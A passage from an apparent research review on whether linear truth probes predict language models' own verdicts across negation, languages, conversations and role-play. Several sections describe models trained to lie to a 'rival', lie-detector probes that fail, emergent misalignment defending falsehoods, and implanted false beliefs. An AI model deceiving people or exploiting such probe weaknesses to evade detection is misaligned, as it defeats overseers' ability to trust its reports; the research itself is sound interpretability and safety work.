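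Average scores also can't show whether the probe and the model fail on the same statements. Suppose that after some typos are added, each misjudges 200 out of 1,000 statements. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about 40 of them and give the same verdict on about 68% of the statements. If they share 180, they will agree on 96%, and the probe will predict the model's verdicts very well, although both are 80% accurate in either case. Haller and colleagues' results show that readings and judgements both get worse under many of the same changes, but not that one predicts the other.

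Haller and colleagues' new probes did as well on negated statements as on plain ones, but Llama 3.1 8B's own judgements became less accurate. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a larger difference of this kind in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. It measures the separation between true and false statements with d′, the difference between their average scores in standard deviations, which is negative when false statements score higher.

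| Base model | Probes that decode negated statements | Probe from simple statements, applied to negated ones | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | AUC = 1 | d′ = −1.28 | d′ = 0.80 |
| Apertus | AUC = 1 | d′ = −1.43 | d′ = −0.88 |

In Apertus, the probe that fails the transfer test is the better guide to the model's answers. This inverted probe ranks negated statements backwards, and so do the answers, as if both tracked whether city and country belong together and ignored the "not". The probe with a perfect score finds information that the model has but doesn't use correctly in its answers. In OLMo 2, the answers lean weakly towards the truth, so the inverted probe gets their overall direction wrong. *Represented but misread* doesn't test whether the answers follow the inverted probe statement by statement, but it finds that further training after the base stage corrected the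 answers where the base model had got negation wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes are harder to judge if the model itself mishandles "not", because a probe that reverses on negated sentences could then be reading the belief that guides the model's answers. Testing this would require comparing the probe's output with the model's answers as well as with the facts.

More recent models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Certain attention heads and neurons suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category, such as "Paris". When this mechanism is too weak, the model still gives the original answer.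 The models were asked to produce answers rather than judge statements, so their errors don't show that they had false beliefs about Madrid.

### When "neither" counts as true

A reading might also depend on how the researcher defines "true". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in 16 open models in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using the probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed for statements that may be true, false or neither. They first trained it to separate true statements from everything else, which included false statements, statements with invented names, statements about fiction (such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean), and random vectors that matched no sentence.

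They then moved one of these groups to the "true" side, retrained the probe, and counted retractions, meaning true statements that the original probe had accepted and the new one rejected. They also tested the models' behaviour by asking whether each true statement was true, false or neither, then asking again with 100 invented or fictional statements placed before the question. The table shows retractions as a share of all true statements tested.

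| What changed | Cities | Medicine | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: invented names count as true | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe: fiction counts as true | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Probe: random vectors count as true | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Answers: invented names in the prompt | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Answers: fiction in the prompt | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

Invented names caused the most retractions in every subject, both in the probes and in the model's answers. Dies and colleagues conclude that the instability in a model's judgements comes from unfamiliar content. But for cities, relabelling random vectors disturbed the probe almost as much, so part of the effect may have little to do with meaning.

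The least stable subject also differs between the probes and the answers. Part of the reason, as Dies and colleagues suggest, is that the models accepted more of the city statements to begin with and so had more to retract. But even as a share of the statements accepted at the start, word definitions are the least stable subject for the probes and the most stable for the answers. Invented names caused retraction rates of 2% for cities, 6% for medicine and 47% for word definitions in the probes, compared with 59%, 66% and 53% in the answers.

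One reason may be that the two versions change different things. Retraining a probe moves the boundary between "true" and "not true" without changing the model's activations, while adding 100 sentences to the prompt does change them. A closer comparison would keep the original probe, apply it to each statement with the 100 sentences in front, and check whether it rejects the same statements as the model.

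## Is the same fact encoded alike in another language or another model?

A model can answer a factual question correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens, using about 800 questions put to 14 open-weight models in each of 13 languages. Every answer is a country, as in "In which country is Mumbai located?". The study pairs each language with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia, and compares the models' answers when a question is in the correct country's language with their answers when it is in another language.

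All 14 models made more mistakes in other languages than in a fact's home language. Llama-3-70B got 2.4% of the home-language questions wrong and 9.9% of the rest. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 10% and 46%. Several models answered correctly that Rashed Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

Some of this gap may not come from missing knowledge. A model that always answered "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic would get every home-language question right without knowing any of the facts. A model may also fail to recognise a name. Asked in Hindi where Dijon is, Llama-3-70B answered Brazil, apparently because it mistook the Hindi spelling for part of "Rio de Janeiro". In English, it placed Dijon in France and named the region.

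Models sometimes answer questions better in the original language than in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, machine-translated multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic datasets into English. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 72% of the Chinese questions right in the original and 61% in English. Telling it to think in Chinese about the English version raised its score only to 64%. The machine translation may have spoiled some questions, and two of the four models did better in English on the Arabic set. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) used professional translations of TruthfulQA into four languages of Spain and found a smaller gap in truthfulness between languages than expected.

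### Facts learned only in English

A model that gets a fact right in two languages may have learned it separately in each. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, prevented this in a model with 572 million parameters. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned. They chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and deleted every sentence in the Persian text that mentioned the subject of any of them.

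The model then had to pick the right completion of a Persian sentence from five options, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The wrong options were close to the right one. For a capital, they included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. This made it harder to succeed by loose association, for instance by matching an Iranian name with any Iranian city. The table shows how often the model chose correctly in Persian when it had the same fact right in English and when it did not.

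| Training | Fact right in English | Fact wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Then Persian, without the subjects | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Then Persian, without sentences naming both subject and answer | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Then Persian, with nothing removed | 59.7% | 32.1% |

Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no real difference, so the shortage of Persian text doesn't explain the drop from 59.7% to 39.9%.

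The 39.9% still includes lucky guesses. Suppose that when a fact hasn't carried over, the model guesses right 24.4% of the time, which is its success rate on facts it gets wrong in English. Then only about a fifth of the facts it got right in English carried over, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.244 is about 0.40. The share is somewhat higher if some of the English answers were also lucky guesses.

Facts about subjects that appeared often in the English text carried over best. The success rate reached 51% for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, compared with 82% for the same subjects when the Persian text was complete. Facts about Persian culture hardly carried over because their subjects were rare in English.

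One possible explanation is that the model had never seen these names in Persian script and didn't know whom the sentences were about. Oji and colleagues reintroduced the names in neutral sentences that revealed none of the facts, but success fell further, to 35.6%. The repetitive sentences may themselves have hurt performance. The experiment covers only one small model and two languages with different scripts, and larger models may share more between languages.

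Given these findings, the attribution "the model believes that Einstein died in Princeton" is incomplete. It should name the language, as in "when asked in English", unless someone has checked that the language makes no difference. Otherwise a reader could expect the same answer in Persian, where this small model would often pick another city.

### Matching two models by a rotation

If a multilingual model's activations for a fact look alike in different languages, the likeness might come from joint training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared models that had each learned a single language from separate text. Each model had only 125 million parameters.

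No two of them need use the same numbers for the same purpose, so comparing their activations directly makes little sense. Zhou and colleagues first looked for a rotation that would match them. They ran about 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through each pair of models and used most of them to find the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

Each row of X is the activation for a sentence in one model, and the same row of Y is the activation for its translation in the other. The condition on W allows it to rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them, so all lengths and angles stay the same. Finding the best W is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition splits XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, roughly a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and dropping the stretch gives W = UVᵀ.

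For sentences not used in fitting, the rotated activation was closest to the correct translation's activation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible maps reduced the average squared distance but matched sentences to the correct translation less often, about 81% of the time.

An invented example shows what happens if someone skips the rotation. Each activation has two numbers, and the German model's arrangement is the English model's rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

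| Country | English model | German model |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Japan | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Egypt | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Peru | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

If we copy the English activation for France, (1, 0), into the German model, it means Peru there, and the model should name Lima as the capital. The quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so it takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), which means France in the German model. We could work out this turn from France and Japan alone, and it would also place Egypt and Peru correctly.

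Zhou and colleagues tested the real rotations in the same way, by patching:

1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and record the activations at the country's name.
2. Rotate them with the matrices already fitted to ordinary sentences.
3. Run the German model on the same sentence about another country, such as Japan, and replace its activations at that country's name, from a chosen layer to the last.
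4. Check whether "Paris" has become more probable as the next word.

They did this for 870 pairs of countries and five target languages: French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. To set a same-language ceiling, they also patched in activations from the target model's own run on the first country, which succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the language. Rotated English activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases and random vectors in about 50%. Unrotated English activations did worse than random vectors, more often lowering the intended capital's probability, much as the vector for France pointed to Peru.

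The rotations were fitted to general text, not to capitals or any other relation. The next table gives success rates from English to German for seven kinds of fact.

| Fact | German activation | Rotated English activation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| Country of a city | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Continent of a country | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| City of a landmark | 77% | 61% | 39% |
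| Author of a work | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Composer of a work | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Inventor of an invention | 55% | 70% | 39% |

The rotated activation beats the random vector for every relation, though the result for composers covers only 56 pairs and could be due to chance. The rotation seems to carry over the information the German model needs about which country, city or work the sentence concerns.

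A patch can count as a success here by making "Paris" more probable, even if "Tokyo" remains the more probable answer. A patch that only makes the country less clear could also succeed, by making many capitals more probable at once. Zhou and colleagues saw this happen with a more flexible map, and left that map out of the main results because it often raised the probability of the original capital more than that of the new one. They also chose the first patched layer for each language after seeing which worked best. With the one fixed layer used in the table, the figure for German capitals drops from 85% to 80%.

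Larger models also resemble one another. In five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, a similarity score that ignores rotations averaged 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for mismatched ones. Zhou and colleagues didn't try patching between these models, and none of their tests concerns truth. The results make it plausible that a researcher could use a rotation to transfer a probe from one model to another, but they don't show that the probe's readings would predict the second model's behaviour.

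### Truth probes in other languages

A truth probe trained on English can fail on Arabic if the same model's truth direction is rotated between the two languages. If the directions are 90 degrees apart, the probe does no better than chance on Arabic, and if they are 180 degrees apart, it labels true statements false and false ones true.

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, compared probes with verdicts in eight models and eight languages. They showed each model 1,500 claims, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming", and asked whether each was TRUE or FALSE. They trained a separate probe for each language. The table gives AUCs for four of the models, and the non-English figures are averages over seven languages.

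| Model | Verdicts in English | Verdicts elsewhere | New probes elsewhere | Verdicts elsewhere after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The clearest case is Llama 3B in Arabic, where a probe scored 0.87 and the model's own verdicts scored 0.52. Anyone who used that probe to attribute beliefs would wrongly expect most of the model's Arabic verdicts to be correct. The probe finds information that the model has but barely uses in its answer, as happened with negated statements in Apertus.

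For the last column, Ahmad and colleagues used a Procrustes rotation and a shift to move each language's activations towards the English ones at up to three layers, then let the model continue from there. They fitted these maps on half of the claims and tested them on the other half. Llama 3B's verdicts in Arabic rose to 0.84, close to its English level, so much of the problem was how the information was encoded, not that it was missing. Across all models, an unconstrained linear map made verdicts worse than no intervention, as did a rotation fitted to mismatched claims.

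The answer words were always in English, so part of the problem may have been producing an English word after an Arabic prompt. The rotation also doesn't always help this much. In Arabic, Mistral 7B's verdicts improved only from 0.59 to 0.67.

Because each language got its own probe, this is a refitting test and doesn't show whether the English probe would have worked unchanged. The closest transfer tests concern hallucination, where the probe has to detect that a model's answer is wrong or unsupported, and their results conflict. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained probes on English data for four models and found that they did significantly worse in other languages. Training on all the languages together raised the scores to nearly the level of a probe trained in the test language. This resembles the result for negation, where a probe trained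 on both forms learned a direction that worked for both.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports much better transfer. Singh asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions about a given passage in English, Hindi, or Hindi with many content words replaced by English ones. Probes trained on the English answers had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on the mixed text, and those trained on the Hindi answers had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Singh also cites *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which translated questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic, as evidence of strong transfer from English.

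Singh's figures may overstate the probes' performance. The English probes did better on mixed text than any probe did on English, where the best reached 0.77 to 0.84, so something about the mixed cases must have made them easy to sort. The scoring may be the reason, because it counted an answer as supported only if it shared enough words with the expected one. A correct answer in the wrong language would then count as a hallucination, and a probe could succeed by detecting the answer's language. Under this scoring, Mistral gave supported answers to 61% of the English questions but under 1% of the Hindi and mixed ones, which is surprisingly low when the answer is in the passage. Mistral's AUC of 0.99 on mixed text was calculated with fewer than 23 supported answers.

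These probes also test an answer against a passage, rather than testing whether the model takes a statement about the world to be true. Neither Singh nor Ahmad and colleagues test whether a truth probe fitted in English and left unchanged predicts the model's verdicts in another language.

### One encoding, two encodings or two stores

A model that judges statements in both English and Arabic could encode the same fact in several ways, each predicting different behaviour. It could use a shared encoding, so that a sentence and its translation produce nearly the same activations, at least along the truth direction. It could use two encodings related by a simple map such as a rotation. Or it could store the fact in its weights separately for each language.

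| Test | Shared encoding | Two encodings and a simple map | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the English probe unchanged in Arabic | Predicts the Arabic answers | Fails or reads backwards | Could do either |
| Compare answers in the two languages | Same answers, including the same mistakes | Same answers if later layers can read both forms; otherwise Arabic is worse on most subjects | Answers can differ from fact to fact |
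| Teach the model a fact only in English | It can use the fact in Arabic | It can if later layers can read both forms | It can't use the fact in Arabic |

Separate stores are compatible with either of the other arrangements. Zhou and colleagues' English and German models share no weights, so each must store the world's capitals separately, yet a rotation links their activations. Finding a rotation between two languages in one model therefore doesn't show that the model stores its facts only once.

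Ahmad and colleagues improved results by rotating activations, which suggests that a fact has two encodings, at least in the smaller models. But they attribute more than half of the average gap between English and the other languages to weaker information in the activations, which rotation cannot repair. Separate stores for each language better explain the low carry-over into Persian. They also better explain why a model gets Al Shashai's nationality right only in Arabic, unless it failed to recognise the name in other languages.

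Results from large models are harder to interpret. Qwen 32B's verdicts were almost as good in the other languages as in English. This could be because the languages share an encoding, or because the model learned the same well-known facts separately in each language. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need facts that appear in only one language in a large model's training text.

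A probe can still be reliable if a model stores a fact separately in each language, as long as the model represents truth along the same direction in both. But if the probe correctly shows that the model treats a statement as true in Arabic and its translation as false in English, averaging the two readings gives a degree of belief of about 0.5, which doesn't predict the model's answer in either language.

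## Does the reading hold when the conversation or role changes?

The same question, in the same words, can open a conversation or come after ten messages about something else. Attention draws on all the earlier text, so the activations will differ. Some of that difference ought to affect what the model believes, just as someone who has read that four children are playing in water should be more confident that the children are wet.

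In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how probes respond to earlier sentences. They trained one probe, a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, on answers to school science questions with no relevant facts before them. On new answers presented the same way, its average probability was 0.50. As it should, the average rose to 0.78 after facts that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after facts that counted against it. But unrelated facts typically moved the reading about 90% as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it just as far. When the training data included relevant facts, irrelevant text had a little over half the effect of relevant facts.

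Schouten and colleagues also steered Llama-2-13B by pushing the activations for a supporting fact towards "false". The probe's probability for the answer fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the truth direction to carry information from one sentence to the next. But they measured the effect with a probe reading, not with the model's answers.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

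A conversation can have a much larger effect without providing any evidence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the factual answer. They recorded the activation at the answer word after adding "Yes" to each question and, separately, "No", so they had readings even for answers the model wouldn't have chosen. They then fitted a logistic regression to general questions, mostly basic science, to find a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers.

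They summarise the readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, other answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher overall. This example uses two of their questions with invented scores. They count "No" as the factual answer to both. (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

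| Question | Factual and other answer, at the start | Difference | Factual and other answer, after a conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | 3 and −2 | 5 | 2 and −2 | 4 |
| Do you experience qualia? | 2 and −1 | 3 | −1 and 2 | −3 |

The margin falls from 8 to 1 but stays positive, which hides the reversal on the second question. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating separate margins for general questions and questions about the topic of the conversation.

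In the simplest test, the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. The model gives two, one of which is that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The instruction weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers to other science questions, and the model's two example answers reversed it. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked whichever answer the model treated as appropriate in the conversation. They therefore fitted a new direction to the general questions, both with and without the opposite-day conversation, and labelled the answers by the facts in both cases. The new direction had to keep factual answers on the same side even when the model was supposed to avoid them.

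They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres, and eventually describes itself as a god. The readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative, even with the new direction. The next table shows how often Gemma itself gave the factual answer.

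| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | |
| Chakras | 78% | | | 0% |

In both replayed conversations, the model's answers on the topic moved in the same direction as the readings. A reading taken during the chakra conversation would therefore have predicted Gemma's answers there fairly well, while one taken beforehand would have predicted them wrongly. These results are averages, so they don't show whether readings and answers changed on the same questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one about the model's consciousness, because it is debatable whether anyone knows the factual answers to questions about that consciousness.

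The readings changed just as much when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Fiction had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after Gemma wrote a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and a story about a conscious model named Gemma moved them only slightly more. The readings also reversed in the 12B version of Gemma but changed little in the 4B version, so larger models don't seem less prone to the effect.

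Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The readings on chakras then moved part of the way back towards the facts. The margin for general facts shrank, but Gemma still answered 95% of those questions correctly, so the weaker reading didn't mean worse answers.

Steering had inconsistent effects as well. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer, to predict whether "Yes" was factual. With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to everything. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. Someone who had tested the direction only without a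 prior conversation could therefore be wrong about which answer it would make more likely after one.

### Three explanations

There are at least three reasons why a reading might reverse. The belief may have changed, so that the model now takes the statement to be false. The encoding may have changed while the belief stayed the same. Or the probe may have been tracking the expected answer all along, meaning the one that the instructions or the conversation call for, which in its training data was always the true one. The three explanations make different predictions:

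| Test | The belief changed | The encoding changed | The probe tracked the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model a task outside the role that depends on the answer | It acts on the new answer | It acts on the old answer | It acts on the old answer |
| Fit a new probe to other topics in the same conversation, using data where truth and the expected answer differ | The new answer reads as true | The old answer reads as true | The old answer reads as true |
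| Ask for the opposite answer and change nothing else | The original probe's reading stays the same | The original probe's reading stays the same | The original probe's reading reverses |

The third explanation fits opposite day well, since one instruction and two examples reversed the readings even for basic science. The other conversations are harder to explain this way because general facts kept their readings. The truth direction as a whole can't have reversed, so any change of encoding would have to be limited to the topic under discussion. The swings during the argument count against a lasting change of belief. Lampinen and colleagues attribute them to role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows.

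One possible reason the direction still reversed, even though it had been trained to ignore opposite-day instructions, is that the character in the chakra conversation sincerely believes the false answers, whereas nobody does on opposite day. The direction might represent what the current speaker takes to be true, like the content that belongs to Marie and not to the model writing her lines. (Whether a state that exists only within a role can be the model's own belief is a philosophical question.) Lampinen and colleagues didn't give Gemma tasks outside the role, so their results can't rule out a temporary change of belief.

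### Truth and the prescribed answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the third explanation with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so the bit can't be inferred from the letter alone. The probe reads the activation just before the answer.

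Suppose we fit a probe only to the ally trials. The scores here are invented.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in the ally rows, so fitting a probe to either is the same calculation and gives the same probe. In the rival rows they are opposites. The scores there put the trial with bit 0 above the trial with bit 1, so the probe has an AUC of 0 for the truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. With more trials the AUC could take other values, but any pair ranked correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other. On rival trials, therefore,

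AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

with ties counting as half for each label.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to the rival on every trial tested. Across three training runs, final-layer probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Because the prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the truth, the same probes had an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model always gave that answer to rivals, so the probes predicted its lies almost perfectly. Their low AUC for the truth therefore doesn't show that training had hidden or erased the truth.

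To break the tie, Jayabahu fitted new probes to ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. These probes had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival activations in all three runs. A linear probe can't work out the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, just as it can't work out the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and whose turn it is. The activations must therefore contain information beyond those two things. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so breaking the tie may not account for all the improvement. They also needed labelled lies, which a developer won't have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

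The probe might also just be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a second version of the game, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two queue lengths. Jayabahu tested this version on a Gemma 2 9B model that had been instructed to lie, without any reward training. Mixed probes stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas they could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay suggests that they were reading something the model had computed. However, no model lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

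A probe fitted to ally trials doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. In a Llama model and a Mistral model that learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes mostly tracked the truth, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97. So the identity shows which properties the fitting data can't distinguish, but not which of them a particular probe will track.

Refitting the probe in each context doesn't solve the problem if the new data contain the same confound. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about how to treat rivals and fitted a new probe for each, using only ally trials. On rival trials, the new probes' AUCs for the truth ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while a single probe fitted under another instruction and left unchanged stayed between 0.88 and 1.00. For one instruction, both the new and the unchanged probe classified every held-out ally trial correctly,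 but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.08 and the unchanged one 0.99. An apparent change of encoding can therefore come from the refitting itself.

Jayabahu also found that being able to read the truth gave little control over the model's answers. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

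### Other properties that go with truth

The prescribed answer is not the only thing that can stand in for truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it:

- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.
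- **A character's belief:** The prompt introduces Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so.
- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more probable continuation.

They tried eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception, and every one failed at least one of the tests.

They also had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They define a model's default belief by its behaviour, as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. In the hardest test, they placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same role-playing prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the role. Many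 of the eight probes failed this test.

A new linear probe, trained on both elementary facts and answers that conflicted with the instructions, separated true from false answers best and passed all three tests. This suggests that the activations still distinguish what the assistant would call true while the model plays a character who disagrees, and that many earlier probes missed this because of their training data.

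### How context changes the truth direction

The second explanation, a changed encoding, implies that context can turn the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures such turns in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts make the model either support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. Subtracting the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one gives a truth vector. If v is the vector without the passage and w is the vector with it, the two measurements are

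θ = arccos[(v · w) / (|v| |w|)] and |w|² / |v|²

The first is the angle between the vectors, and the second shows whether the passage pushes true and false responses further apart. For example, if v = (3, 0) and w = (3, 4), the angle is about 53 degrees and the ratio is about 2.8. A probe along v would still work, because the gap between true and false along v is 3 in both cases.

In all four models, the angle between the two vectors was roughly 90 degrees in the early layers, became much smaller in the middle ones, then levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratio was between 1.01 and 1.34, depending on the dataset, but the other models showed a less consistent increase.

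These measurements can't distinguish a change in how the model encodes truth from a change in how it encodes the instructed response. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, which leaves the angle and the ratio unchanged. The results therefore describe how a passage alters the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever is correct. The geometric changes also didn't consistently coincide with changes in the probability that the model would answer "True" or "False".

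### Playing a historical character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a truth probe follows the beliefs of characters from the past. They used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each, they wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would probably have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They gave models these roles in four ways:

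- a system prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the conversation without naming the character;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- character training, which teaches the model a written account of the character's outlook and then trains it on its own reflections in that role.

The system prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B answer every question about its identity in character. Under all four methods, the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have accepted also rose relative to its scores for falsehoods the character would have rejected. But the accepted falsehoods still didn't score like true statements. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised them by only 0.05, to 0.43. Truths the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

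Some of the selective effect depends little on the particular character. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced a character's biography with facts from other characters' lives, Llama still showed about three quarters of the effect.

They compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, here harmful medical advice, misbehaves much more widely. They also had each model assert a falsehood, then challenged the model or asked it a question whose answer depended on that falsehood. The table gives the results for Llama.

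| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores are only roughly comparable, because they come from different layers and the last row covers different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, the fine-tuned model sounded like the character without relying much on the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

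Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, so a new probe was trained for each fine-tuned model. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed a rise at least as large as the new probe's, so refitting doesn't explain the result. The result for character training is less clear. At layer 56, falsehoods the character would have accepted gained 0.20 more than other falsehoods with the new probe, but only 0.04 more with the original one. Recalibrating the original probe without changing its direction raised the 0.04 to 0.39, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the probe is calibrated.

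These shifts are modest, but Lampinen and colleagues found reversals. They took readings at the model's answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this placement doesn't show whether the model would have made the statement itself. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, so other differences probably matter more, such as whether the model has already argued for the false claim over several turns.

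Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the readings predicted behaviour for individual statements. In the fine-tuned models, the chance of standing by a falsehood rose from about 7% when the statement's probe score was one standard deviation below average to 27% when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but positive for 14 of the 15 characters. In the model with emergent misalignment, scores didn't predict which falsehoods within a category it would defend. That model also defended ordinary factual errors, which suggests a general reluctance to back down.

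They caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The probe was also trained on plain text. When they tested it on statements in Llama's chat format, it separated true from false well at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. This weakens the link with individual statements, because the scores that predicted the fine-tuned models' behaviour came from layer 30.

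## Does it matter how the belief was put into the model?

Researchers rarely know how a model acquired the beliefs it already has, but they can implant a false belief themselves and check whether different ways of implanting the same content lead to the same readings of the model's internals and the same behaviour. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 falsehoods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They measured "belief depth", or how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deep belief should affect related tasks, survive scrutiny and resemble true statements in the model's activations.

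### Three ways to implant a falsehood

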